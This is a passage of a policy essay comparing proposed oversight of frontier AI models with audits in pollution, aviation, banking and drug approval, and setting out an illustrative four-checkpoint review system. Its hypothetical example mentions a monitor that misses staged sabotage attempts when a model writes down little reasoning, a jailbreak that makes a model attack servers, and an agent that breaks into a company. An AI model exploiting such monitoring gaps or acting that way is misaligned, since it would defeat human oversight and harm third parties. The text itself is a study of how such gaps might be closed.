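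Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the world would lose great benefits, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Thezvi points out that the first reason applies only to a pause that leaves China out, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support one that included everybody. He also says Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or would notice in time if it couldn't. These are fair questions, because the case for slowing down instead of stopping depends on the answers.

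The worry about China also applies to Amodei's own plan. He puts the American lead at 6 to 12 months at most. People could keep working with the previous model during each 90-day wait, so two waits would use up less than six months of that lead. But the lost time would add up with each generation of models, which may be one reason he also wants the United States to seek an understanding with China.

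Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI praised the essay but doubted that Anthropic meant it. He noted that the only federal bill Anthropic had supported was its own draft, and claimed that the draft did none of what the essay describes. That claim goes a little too far, since the draft included testing and regular outside review. Amodei has promised to make his principles a top priority in his advocacy. As an easy test, Bullock proposed that somebody write the strong bill and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it.

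Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, called Amodei's essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. He argues that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who would control it. He thinks that regulating companies that can afford large legal teams would also let those companies write the rules and shut out newcomers. Freedom Bunker quotes another critic who suspected Amodei of wanting to hold back Google, where one manager had spoken of "early signs of recursive self-improvement".

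The suspicion about motives doesn't fit the waiting period very well, because the company with the best model would have the most to lose from leaving it idle, while a start-up well behind the frontier wouldn't have to wait at all. Le Pogam's worry about officials is more serious. The closest Amodei comes to an answer is that officials could block models only under clear procedures, but he hasn't said what they would have to prove or who could overrule them.

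Officials are already trying to stop development without such a law. In late September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until OpenAI had guardrails approved by third parties. A fixed waiting period would leave officials less discretion than a halt like that, because everyone would know its length in advance. Amodei's version gives officials discretion mainly through the power to extend the wait. Congress could limit that power by capping the number of extensions or letting a judge review each one.

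## Outside review in other industries

Many proposals for overseeing AI borrow from industries that governments already supervise. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners and has based a plan for mandatory testing on aviation rules. Hassabis wants a body like the one that regulates brokers. Requiring approval before release would treat models much as American law treats medicines. Some of these arrangements have failed badly. Researchers have measured how well others work, and the best evidence comes from factories in western India.

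### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1995, farmers in Gujarat, India, went to court over factory waste in an irrigation canal. The High Court responded by requiring polluting plants to undergo outside audits in addition to the state regulator's inspections, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019).

Plants chose and paid their own auditors, under rules that otherwise looked strict. Auditors had to visit each plant in three seasons of the year, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors evidently didn't take all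 the samples. The regulator thought the reports were useless and hardly reviewed them.

The researchers worked with the regulator for two years on an experiment with 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. They left about half the plants, chosen at random, under the old system and made four changes for the others:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
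2. The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned more, and the least accurate earned less.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants met the limit for particulate matter, the fine dust in chimney smoke, but the colleges found that 59 per cent exceeded it. For most plants, auditors had reported readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

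| Plants just below the particulate limit | According to auditors | According to the colleges |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came mainly from the incentives rather than from better auditors joining the scheme.

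Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the researchers' own research centre, describes this as a 28 per cent cut in air and water pollutants, but the paper found a clear fall only in water pollution. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the limits hardly rose. This fits the way the regulator punished plants. It threatened to close plants or cut off their power in over 70 per cent of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases where a plant was only slightly over.

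The experiment can't show how much each of the four changes contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses for accuracy began, so the bonuses probably helped. The researchers think the changes depended on one another. With rechecks alone, auditors would still have a reason to seek a reputation for leniency, and underpaid auditors might skip the sampling no matter who chose them.

Gujarat introduced random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015, but 3ie reports that by 2019 officials had still not introduced the on-site rechecks, the part of the reform that catches auditors who cheat.

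More inspections don't necessarily help much either. In a second Gujarat experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues doubled the rate of official inspections at some plants and assigned the extra visits at random (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). Compliance rose only slightly. In the researchers' simulations, inspections where the regulator chose the targets reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. An AI evaluator who can follow up suspicions is therefore likely to achieve more than one who must stick to questions agreed with the developer.

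### Applying the Gujarat reforms to AI

Paying AI evaluators from a common pool should be fairly easy. Developers could pay a levy to a public body, which would choose the evaluators and set their fees.

Random assignment would be harder for frontier AI because it requires many auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, and far fewer organisations can evaluate a frontier model. New evaluators also need time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where auditors face this problem.

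Rechecks would work for some AI tests but not others. In Gujarat, the colleges measured the same pollutants at the same outlets with the same methods as the auditors. A second evaluator could rerun a set of jailbreaks on the same version of a model, but nobody has a way to measure whether a model could replace a leading biologist. When the UK's AI Security Institute and OpenAI ran similar tests of whether Astra would attack forbidden targets, they ranked it differently against its predecessor. A disagreement like that would have been a reason to suspect the auditor in Gujarat, but two AI testers may disagree even if both are honest and competent. Paying them for accuracy would make little sense until they agree on what to measure.

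The reform also depended on a regulator that could close a plant. If California assigned evaluators to developers but gave officials no power to act on the findings, it would probably get more honest reports but little change in the developers' behaviour.

### Why auditors become lenient

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses evidence from other kinds of audit to examine how outsiders should check AI systems. It mainly covers products such as hiring software, but its evidence on auditors also applies to frontier models.

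Much of the research on outside review in other industries agrees with the Gujarat results. Car owners who can choose an emissions tester favour lenient ones and are less likely to return to a station that fails their car. Consultants who advise on chief executives' pay recommend higher salaries when they also sell the company other services. The finding about consultants is a good reason to separate evaluation from technical help, such as Goodfire's work for OpenAI.

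A study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before. Evidence that replacing auditors regularly helps is mixed, because a new auditor lacks the knowledge the previous one had built up. Organizations that evaluate AI models could replace part of each team every year, so that the team always includes both newcomers and people who know the company.

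Companies can also weaken an audit by controlling what the auditor sees. Audits by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers missed major violations partly because managers screened the information and interviews in advance. OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo Research may interview, so Apollo could miss problems for the same reason.

Independent inspectors may disagree. In one study, food-safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed on how to apply the health code 60 per cent of the time. Training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent in a randomised trial. AI assessors have less experience and a much vaguer code, so they would probably benefit from assessing the same evidence separately and then comparing conclusions.

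Publishing findings can improve audits, but it can also reveal secrets. The American body that inspects financial auditors doesn't publish certain criticisms if the audit firm fixes the problem within 12 months. AI evaluators could similarly give a developer time to fix a jailbreak before describing it, though 12 months would be far too long for a model already on sale.

Raji and colleagues warn that an outside audit may be no better than a company's own review if the company picks and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor examines and faces few consequences afterwards. They acknowledge that their evidence is selective and that the parts of an audit system may interact. For example, better access may help only if the auditor is also independent.

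### Boeing and delegated certification

An airline can't carry passengers on a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified the design. The FAA has too few engineers to check every part itself. It delegates some of the work to manufacturers under a programme that Congress required. At Boeing, employees called authorised representatives check designs against federal rules on the FAA's behalf, while Boeing still pays them.

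This arrangement failed with the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a sensor gave false readings. The final report by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) found repeated and serious failures by both Boeing and the FAA.

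The committee found "inherent conflicts of interest" in the delegation. According to Business Jet Traveler, an authorised representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass them on to the FAA, and Boeing did not adequately change the design. The committee also criticised Boeing for withholding information from the FAA and its customers, although the law had not required Boeing to share it. Approval of the aircraft depended on an assumption in federal guidelines that pilots would respond to the fault within four seconds. A safety case for an AI model similarly depends on assumptions about how quickly a monitor will catch an escape.

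Boeing had also not classified MCAS as critical to safety. In an earlier report quoted by Good Morning America, the committee said this helped Boeing avoid closer FAA scrutiny and additional pilot training. AI developers have a similar opportunity when they decide whether their own models have crossed a capability threshold. A developer that judges a model to be just below the threshold avoids stronger safeguards and sometimes outside review. The decision may be honest, but outsiders should examine it at least as closely as the safeguards that follow from it.

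The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said the aircraft "was compliant and not safe". An audit that checks only whether a developer follows its own safety framework could likewise find the developer compliant when its model is not safe.

Congress changed the delegation system in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The FAA must now approve the manufacturers' employees who act for it, managers may not interfere with their work, and manufacturers must disclose critical safety information. The act also required an expert panel, which reported in February 2024. According to the FAA's page *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024), the agency accepted all 53 recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone. Congress kept delegation, and there was a case for keeping it. The FAA had used it for decades while flying became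 much safer, and the agency would need many more engineers to do all the work itself.

AI regulators face the same shortage. The European AI Office, for example, already relies heavily on developers' own assessments. A regulator in this position might appoint a developer's safety staff to check models on its behalf. The Boeing case suggests that those employees should report directly to the regulator and that the developer should have no control over their pay or promotion. METR's evaluators at Anthropic start from a better position because METR employs them.

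Aviation has two advantages that AI lacks. First, regulators have an agreed standard, under which a failure that would destroy an aircraft should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and engineers can estimate many failure rates from long experience with similar parts. No comparable figures exist for the chance that a model will help someone make a weapon. Second, regulators can ground an aircraft, as they did with the 737 MAX after the second crash, whereas nobody can withdraw an AI model once its weights are public.

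### Resident bank examiners

American regulators station teams of examiners at the largest banks year-round. The examiners read loan files and internal reports, question managers, and test the bank's estimates of its risks. They grade the bank, normally in confidence, and can order it to fix problems. In 2018, for example, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing until it improved its controls, a restriction that lasted until 2025.

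*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) used the Federal Reserve's division of the country into districts to test whether closer supervision makes banks safer. A bank that is among the largest in its district gets more attention from supervisors than a similar bank in a district with bigger ones. An earlier post about the research on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2016), estimated that being among the five largest banks in a district brings 15 to 50 per cent more supervisory hours.

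The banks that received more attention from supervisors held less risky loans, had less volatile results and suffered less in downturns, but their growth and profits were no lower. This is encouraging for AI oversight, since developers often argue that it will slow them down. But the study was not randomised, and the largest bank in a district may differ from its match in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The researchers also worked for the New York Fed, which supervises banks itself. All the banks in the study were under compulsory supervision, so it provides little evidence about evaluators who are there by invitation.

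Long postings could make examiners too sympathetic to the bank. The clearest evidence comes from other fields. Raji and colleagues cite supplier audits, as well as research showing that credit-rating teams were less accurate when they dealt directly with clients, and that frequent contact gave food inspectors more expertise but increased the risk of social pressure and even bribery. Bank regulators rotate examiners to reduce this danger. METR's evaluators at Anthropic may need regular replacements too.

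Finding a problem doesn't guarantee that anyone fixes it in time. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors when it collapsed in March 2023, only a day after depositors started a run on it. An AI incident can also be over within days, as the attack on Hugging Face was. An evaluator who finds a serious weakness therefore needs a way to get it fixed before an incident occurs, such as a deadline after which the developer must stop using the model.

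Bank examiners can also use measures that hardly exist in AI, such as how much capital a bank has and how many of its borrowers have stopped paying, and they can compare each bank with thousands of others. If a bank fails anyway, the government can repay depositors or arrange a sale, but it could not undo a pandemic that an AI model helped cause.

### Drug approval

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States must prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the medicine works and is safe enough for its intended use. Before testing it on people, the company sends the agency its plan and can normally begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. It then runs trials, usually in three phases with more patients in each, and FDA staff review the results.

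A similar 30-day rule could be useful for AI training. A developer would send officials its plan and safety case before a large training run and could start after 30 days if they raised no objection. Officials could stop a dangerous plan without having to approve every harmless one.

In 1992, Congress let drug companies pay fees so that the FDA could hire more people to review finished medicines. In return, the agency had to decide on an application within 12 months, or six for some especially important drugs, according to Relias Media's *News Briefs*. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001.

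Delaying approval of a medicine can lead to deaths. If a medicine would save 1,000 people a year, getting it to patients 14 months sooner would save nearly 1,200 more. The people who die because of a delay are hard to identify, whereas the victims of a bad medicine can be identified and can sue. An agency may therefore be too cautious, because people will blame it more for a wrongful approval than for a delay. An AI authority would face similar pressure, since few people would notice the benefits they missed while a useful model was under review.

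Deadlines can make reviewers rush. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) describes a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* of drugs approved between 1993 and 2004. The FDA was 3.4 times as likely to approve a drug in the two months before its deadline as at any other time in the review. The trade magazine MM+M reports that 14 per cent of the 97 drugs approved in those two months later had serious safety problems, compared with 3 per cent of 216 other drugs.

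These percentages represent only about 14 drugs in the first group and six or seven in the second. Reviewers may also have taken longest over drugs that were already doubtful, in which case the deadline didn't cause the whole difference. The FDA disputed the study, and Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported that the agency was preparing a rebuttal. Even so, the study is a warning to anyone designing a 20-day review of AI models. Reviewers should be able to extend the deadline once if they publish their reasons. A missed deadline should also not count as permission, just as a medicine stays off the market when the FDA is late.

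The FDA's fees show that an industry can pay for its reviewers without choosing them. Under the old system in Gujarat, plants chose the reviewers they paid. An agency that depends on fees might still hesitate to upset the companies that pay them, but no single company can replace a strict reviewer with a lenient one.

The kind of evidence a drug trial provides is harder to produce in AI. A trial compares patients who take a medicine with similar patients who don't, and the medicine stays the same throughout, whereas a developer may retrain its model or connect it to new tools within weeks. An AI authority would also have fewer chances to learn from its mistakes, because it would review only a few frontier models, while the FDA reviews dozens of new medicines a year.

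A dangerous model could harm people who have never used it, whereas a wrongly approved medicine mostly harms the people who take it. A medicine's maker can also stop selling it, as Merck did with its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, after five years on the market, when a trial confirmed that the drug raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

Delay also matters more in AI, because a frontier model may be out of date after a ten-month review, which takes up a fairly small part of a medicine's life. To save time, the FDA sometimes approves a drug for a serious illness on early evidence, on condition that the company runs further trials, and it can withdraw the approval if those trials fail. An AI authority could do the same with a model that stays on its developer's servers, but not with one whose weights are public. It could let a limited group use the hosted model while evaluators finish the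 longer tests.

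## The cases compared

Aviation, banking and medicine have a standard that the companies under review didn't write, and officials who can act when a company falls short. Few of the arrangements for frontier AI have both, and most of those that would are still proposals:

| Case | Who is covered | When | Who writes the standard | Evidence, and who sees it | Who checks | Who can stop a model | Cost of a breach |
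|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force: EU AI Act and code | Models above 10^25 operations, and others the Commission adds | Training to after release | Developer, but the Commission can reject its reasoning | Report to the AI Office, at most a summary to the public | Evaluators the developer picks, or the Commission's own | Commission, within the EU | Up to 3% of turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
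| In force: California's SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500m revenue | Mainly release | Developer | Public framework and risk summaries, private summaries on internal use | Nobody has to | No official | Up to $1m per violation |
| Enacted: Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Yearly audit from 2028 | Developer | Redacted audit report to the public | Auditor the developer hires | No official | Up to $1m, then $3m |
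| Promised: company frameworks | The company's own models | At thresholds and before release | Developer | Reports and system cards | Staff, and outsiders mostly by invitation | Developer | Bad publicity |
| Promised: embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | Training to release, within agreed limits | Developer | Internal records to evaluators, redacted findings to the public | Evaluators the developer accepts | Developer | Bad publicity |
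| Promised: White House accord | Six companies | Not specified | Company | Not specified | Auditor or evaluator the company picks | Company | No penalty |
| Promised: British and American government tests | Developers that agree | Usually before release | No binding standard | Model access for testers, results to the developer | Government institutes | Developer | No penalty |
| Proposed: FRONTIER Act (July text) | Developers above 10^26 operations, in three tiers | Development, internal use and release | Developer, above a federal minimum | Full assessments to the Commerce Department, redacted ones to the public | Yearly auditor, plus a licensed organisation for the largest | Secretary of Commerce | $1m a day, or $10m a day for defying an order |
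| Proposed: Anthropic's draft | The largest developers | Release and use | Developer, apparently | Public reports, incidents to the Commerce Department | Registered evaluators | Federal judge, if the department asks | Not public |
| Proposed: Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Developers above 10^26 operations | Before release | Energy Department, with no pass mark | Code, data and weights to the department | The department | Nobody, if the developer takes part | At least $1m a day |
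| Proposed: SAFE AI Act (outline) | Frontier developers | Not settled | Federal law | Incident reports, details not settled | Outside reviewers | Officials, in an emergency | Civil penalties |
| Proposed: Amodei's principles | Companies at or near the frontier | Before training, internal use and release | Federal minimum | Risk assessments and incident reports | Agency or licensed bodies, plus embedded evaluators | Officials | Not specified |
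| Proposed: California's experts | Frontier developers | Training to deployment | State | Unredacted findings to regulators | Licensed organisations, perhaps assigned by the state | State officials | Not specified |

New York's RAISE Act would fill much the same row as SB 53.

Under every law now in force, the developer decides how much risk is acceptable, although the European Commission, unlike any Californian official, can reject the developer's reasoning. Consumer groups and AI safety organisations want Congress to change this. In a letter to the Senate's leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they asked for binding standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and more examination of models before both internal and public use.

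The outsiders with the most access have the least power. METR's team at Anthropic can read internal records but can't delay a model. The Commission can keep a model off the European market, but by December 2026 it appears only to have asked questions. The FRONTIER Act would link access and power more closely. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, a licensed verification organisation would see unredacted records, question staff, and send each assessment to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't get a finished report softened before officials saw it.

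American officials can sometimes stop a model without such a law, as they did with Claude Fable 5. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that lawmakers from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the export order and that a legal technology firm sued. The Commerce Department lifted the controls but said it "reserves the right to reevaluate".

The proposals also differ on how early they would involve outsiders. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill carries a penalty of $1 million a day or more, according to LegisTrack, a site that follows legislation. But *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with superhuman AI, objects that developers wouldn't have to disclose anything before training or internal use. The government might not learn of a dangerous ability until the company was ready to sell the model.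 The bill could still lead to stricter rules, since its text on Congress.wiki requires the plan for permanent oversight to recommend licensing requirements.

### Company frameworks and the stronger proposals

Much of the FRONTIER Act resembles what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already do. The bill would require a framework to explain, among other things, capability thresholds, safeguards, security for the weights, and how the company decides on release and internal use. All three companies already publish something on most of these subjects. They also cover many of the same dangers as the bill, although Anthropic has no threshold for hacking. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, and the bill would require verification organisations to report at least every six months. For most models, a good system card would contain much of what the bill would require developers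 to publish at release.

The companies' frameworks fall short mainly because they leave the final decisions to the companies. OpenAI judges for itself whether its safeguards are sufficient, whereas under the bill a verification organisation would judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Anthropic could drop its general pledge to pause by publishing a new version of its policy. Under the bill, a developer could still revise its framework and explain the change afterwards, but the revised framework would have to meet the federal minimum. The Secretary of Commerce could also overrule a company's executives if they wanted to go ahead with a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

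A company that breaks its own framework mostly risks its reputation, unless a law such as SB 53 penalizes the breach. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both set a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, but the FRONTIER Act counts each day as a separate violation, so a 60-day breach could cost $60 million. Defying a provisional emergency order for its full 45 days could cost $450 million. Even that might not deter a company that expected to gain billions, but prison sentences for wilful violations probably would. The Institute for Security and Technology also sees a role for liability for severe harm, with no blanket exemption for developers that comply.

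The companies' documents describe the dangers in more detail than the law does. SB 53 requires large developers to describe their approach to thresholds but doesn't set any. Anthropic specifies how much money and expertise it assumes a team of weapon-makers would have, and OpenAI specifies how much faster AI research must become to count as Critical. Both companies also have thresholds for automated research, which isn't among the catastrophic risks in the FRONTIER Act's July text. No American law covers training in as much detail as OpenAI's guidelines for reinforcement learning, which describe who can veto a run and when it must pause automatically.

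Officials writing a federal standard would therefore probably borrow from the companies, because they would have little time to do anything else. The FRONTIER Act gives the new Under Secretary for AI Security 180 days to write the main rules, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill creates the post in one line of its definitions. Borrowing would be quick and often sensible, but it could also bring in definitions that suit the companies, such as Anthropic's lenient test for automated research.

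### One model at four checkpoints

Parts of these cases can be combined into a system that covers both training and deployment. No government has adopted the illustrative combination below. Suppose a developer plans to train a model using well over 10^26 operations and expects it to be much better at hacking than its predecessor.

| Checkpoint | Evidence due | Reviewer | Who decides | Time allowed | Appeal | Where the parts come from |
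|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Training plan, tests of the previous model, safety case with a written dissent | Licensed organisation assigned by the state | Developer, unless officials object | 30 days | Hearing, with a decision within 30 days | Evidence: Amodei and OpenAI. Reviewer: California's experts. Decision and time: American drug trials. Appeal: FRONTIER Act |
| Internal use | Tests of a version that rarely refuses, tests of the monitoring, security of the weights | Embedded evaluators | Developer, unless officials block it | 60 days before the model may help build its successor | Request to lift a block, with an answer within 14 days | Evidence: company frameworks and guidelines. Reviewer: METR at Anthropic. Decision and time: Amodei. Appeal: FRONTIER Act |
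| Release | Full report on tests, safeguards and remaining risk | Licensed organisation, with a second team repeating some tests | Public authority, which must give permission | 20 working days, with one extension | Federal court | Evidence: European code. Reviewer: FRONTIER Act and Gujarat. Decision: drug approval. Time: AEF-1, with an extension suggested by the FDA's experience. Appeal: FRONTIER Act |
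| Serious incident | Report within 48 hours, then access to records | Outside investigators | An official at once, then a judge within days | 45 days at most for the first order | Hearing, then federal court | Evidence: California's experts and METR's proposal. Reviewer: METR at OpenAI. Decision: FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft. Time and appeal: FRONTIER Act |

The developer files its plan on day 0. The reviewer notices that it tested its sandbox with an old model, which is worse at hacking than the new one should be halfway through training. Officials object on day 12. The developer repeats the test with its strongest current model and agrees to pause if a partly trained version of the new model passes a set score. The officials withdraw their objection and training begins on day 30. If the developer filed the plan while it was still preparing its chips and data, it may have lost no time.

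Training ends on day 130. The embedded evaluators find that the monitor misses a third of staged sabotage attempts when the model writes down little of its reasoning. The developer lets staff use the model for security work but doesn't let the model start training runs. Officials don't need to intervene. Staff can't use the model to improve the next one until day 190.

The release review starts on day 135 and takes four weeks, so it runs during the 60-day wait. Reviewers find a jailbreak that gets the model to attack real servers. The authority lets a small group of vetted security firms use the model, and permits a general release on day 180 after a second team has confirmed that the jailbreak is fixed. If the developer had wanted to publish the weights, the authority would have needed much stronger evidence.

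On day 210, an agent that a customer runs on the model breaks into another company. The developer reports it within 48 hours, and an official orders the developer to cut off the model's access to software tools while leaving ordinary conversation available. The FRONTIER Act allows such narrow orders, and each must state what would end it. Unless an order provides otherwise, it also covers new models trained largely on the restricted model's outputs, so the developer couldn't get round it by training a copy. An order only works if the developer can carry it out, so the example also borrows a duty from the AI Kill Switch Act. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), developers would have to maintain the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models.

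A judge confirms the order three days later. The investigators trace the break-in to a faulty software update, and the developer repairs it and applies to have the order lifted. Officials have 14 days to answer.

The main difficulty with this system would be finding enough reviewers. A single model could occupy a verification organisation, a second testing team, embedded evaluators and investigators, and only a few organisations can do any of this work. An authority short of people could restrict pre-training reviews to developers whose last model came close to a dangerous threshold. Shortening the release review would be riskier, particularly for a model whose weights will be public.

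### Checking promises or judging them

A compliance audit like the one in Illinois is relatively cheap, and two competent auditors should usually agree on whether a company ran a test it had promised. An assessment of adequacy deals with the danger itself, but it costs more and its result is easier to dispute. The FRONTIER Act would use both kinds of review.

Even a finding that the safeguards are inadequate might not change much under that bill. The developer would have 14 days to tell the verification organisation what it had done or intended to do. The organisation would then have seven days to judge whether this was enough, and the Commerce Department would receive its opinion. But the July text has no express penalty for not making the recommended changes, and the Secretary could issue an emergency order only if the risk was imminent. The Under Secretary's regulations might fill this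 gap.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier. This seems to be the most useful amendment proposed. A deadline for fixing a serious weakness would be less drastic than stopping a model, so officials could reasonably set one on weaker evidence.

### When officials don't answer

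If an authority misses its deadline, the law can either let the developer proceed or make it wait. In Europe, releases go ahead by default. American drug law lets trials go ahead by default, but not sales.

Suppose five developers each release four important models a year, and an agency has enough staff to review 12 of them. If the agency's silence counts as permission, eight models a year reach the public without a full review. If it counts as refusal, the queue grows by eight models a year. The first rule protects developers from slow or hostile officials, but it gives anyone who dislikes oversight a reason to keep the agency short of staff. The second makes a full review hard to avoid, but officials could block a release by doing nothing, and the company would have no decision to challenge in court.

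For a model that stays on its developer's servers, the difference between the rules is smaller, since officials can restrict the model later. It therefore makes sense to let a developer train a model, but not release it, if the authority has not answered by the deadline. A court should also be able to order a late authority to decide. Otherwise, an official who wanted to avoid an appeal could leave the application unanswered.

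The White House avoided the issue by making its own review voluntary. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that drafts of the June 2026 order asked for access to new models 90 days before release. The final version asked for "up to" 30 days and ruled out licensing. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, welcomed the shorter period because companies could comply without delaying releases. A review that never delays a release places little burden on developers, but it can't give testers more time when they find something worrying.

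### Who has to prove what

Suppose that, after all the tests, officials think there is a 40 per cent chance that a model could help a trained biologist make a new weapon. The side that bears the burden of proof will probably fail to meet it, so the developer could release the model if the state had to prove it dangerous, but not if the developer had to prove it safe.

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft also differ in how heavy a burden they place on officials. Under the FRONTIER Act, a court could set aside a final order only if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Judges applying this test ask whether an official had reasonable grounds and don't decide the scientific question themselves, so the Secretary's burden would be fairly light. Under Anthropic's draft, officials would have to convince a judge that the danger exists.

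When the state has to prove that a model is dangerous, a developer can gain by testing less, because skipped tests produce no evidence against its model. It can also gain if the model is hard to monitor, as Astra was, because gaps in monitoring make danger harder to prove. If the developer has to prove safety, those gaps weaken its case, so it has a reason to close them. But it also has a reason to choose tests that its model will pass, so outsiders should design some of the tests.

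Putting the burden of proof on developers would keep some harmless models off the market, and smaller companies might struggle to pay for the evidence. Officials would also have to say how much evidence is enough, because no developer can prove that a model will never cause a disaster.

Senate negotiators have discussed dividing the burden of proof. Under the proposal described in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Ya Libnan, the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products. The negotiators were also debating whether officials should have to go through the federal courts to block a release. Either way, a developer would at least have to produce evidence, though nobody had publicly settled which steps counted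 as reasonable.

The burden of proof could also shift from the developer to officials at release, as it does in the example with four checkpoints. The developer makes its case before release. Afterwards, customers rely on the model and the developer has already passed a review, so it is fair to make officials justify an emergency order, provided they can issue it first and prove their case within days.

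### How much to publish

Publication lets outsiders check the reviewers as well as the companies, but it can reveal secrets to competitors and attackers. Companies that expect everything to become public may also write less candid reports.

Secrecy also has advantages in testing. Under the June executive order, agencies are to develop classified benchmarks for hacking ability, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model specifically to pass them, but the public can't judge whether the tests are any good. CyberScoop says AI companies would have significant influence over which models the government tests, so outsiders might not know whether the programme covered the most dangerous ones.

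The FRONTIER Act has a better compromise. The Commerce Department would receive full assessments, while the public would get versions with trade secrets and dangerous details removed. Each assessment would have to describe any material limits on what the reviewers could see. A state attorney general who had signed up to receive the reports could object that a redaction was too broad. The Under Secretary would then have 30 days to decide whether the bill allowed the redaction, and could read the full text in private. But the public couldn't use federal freedom-of-information law to obtain the assessments, so what it could read would depend largely on whether officials were willing to challenge the companies' redactions.
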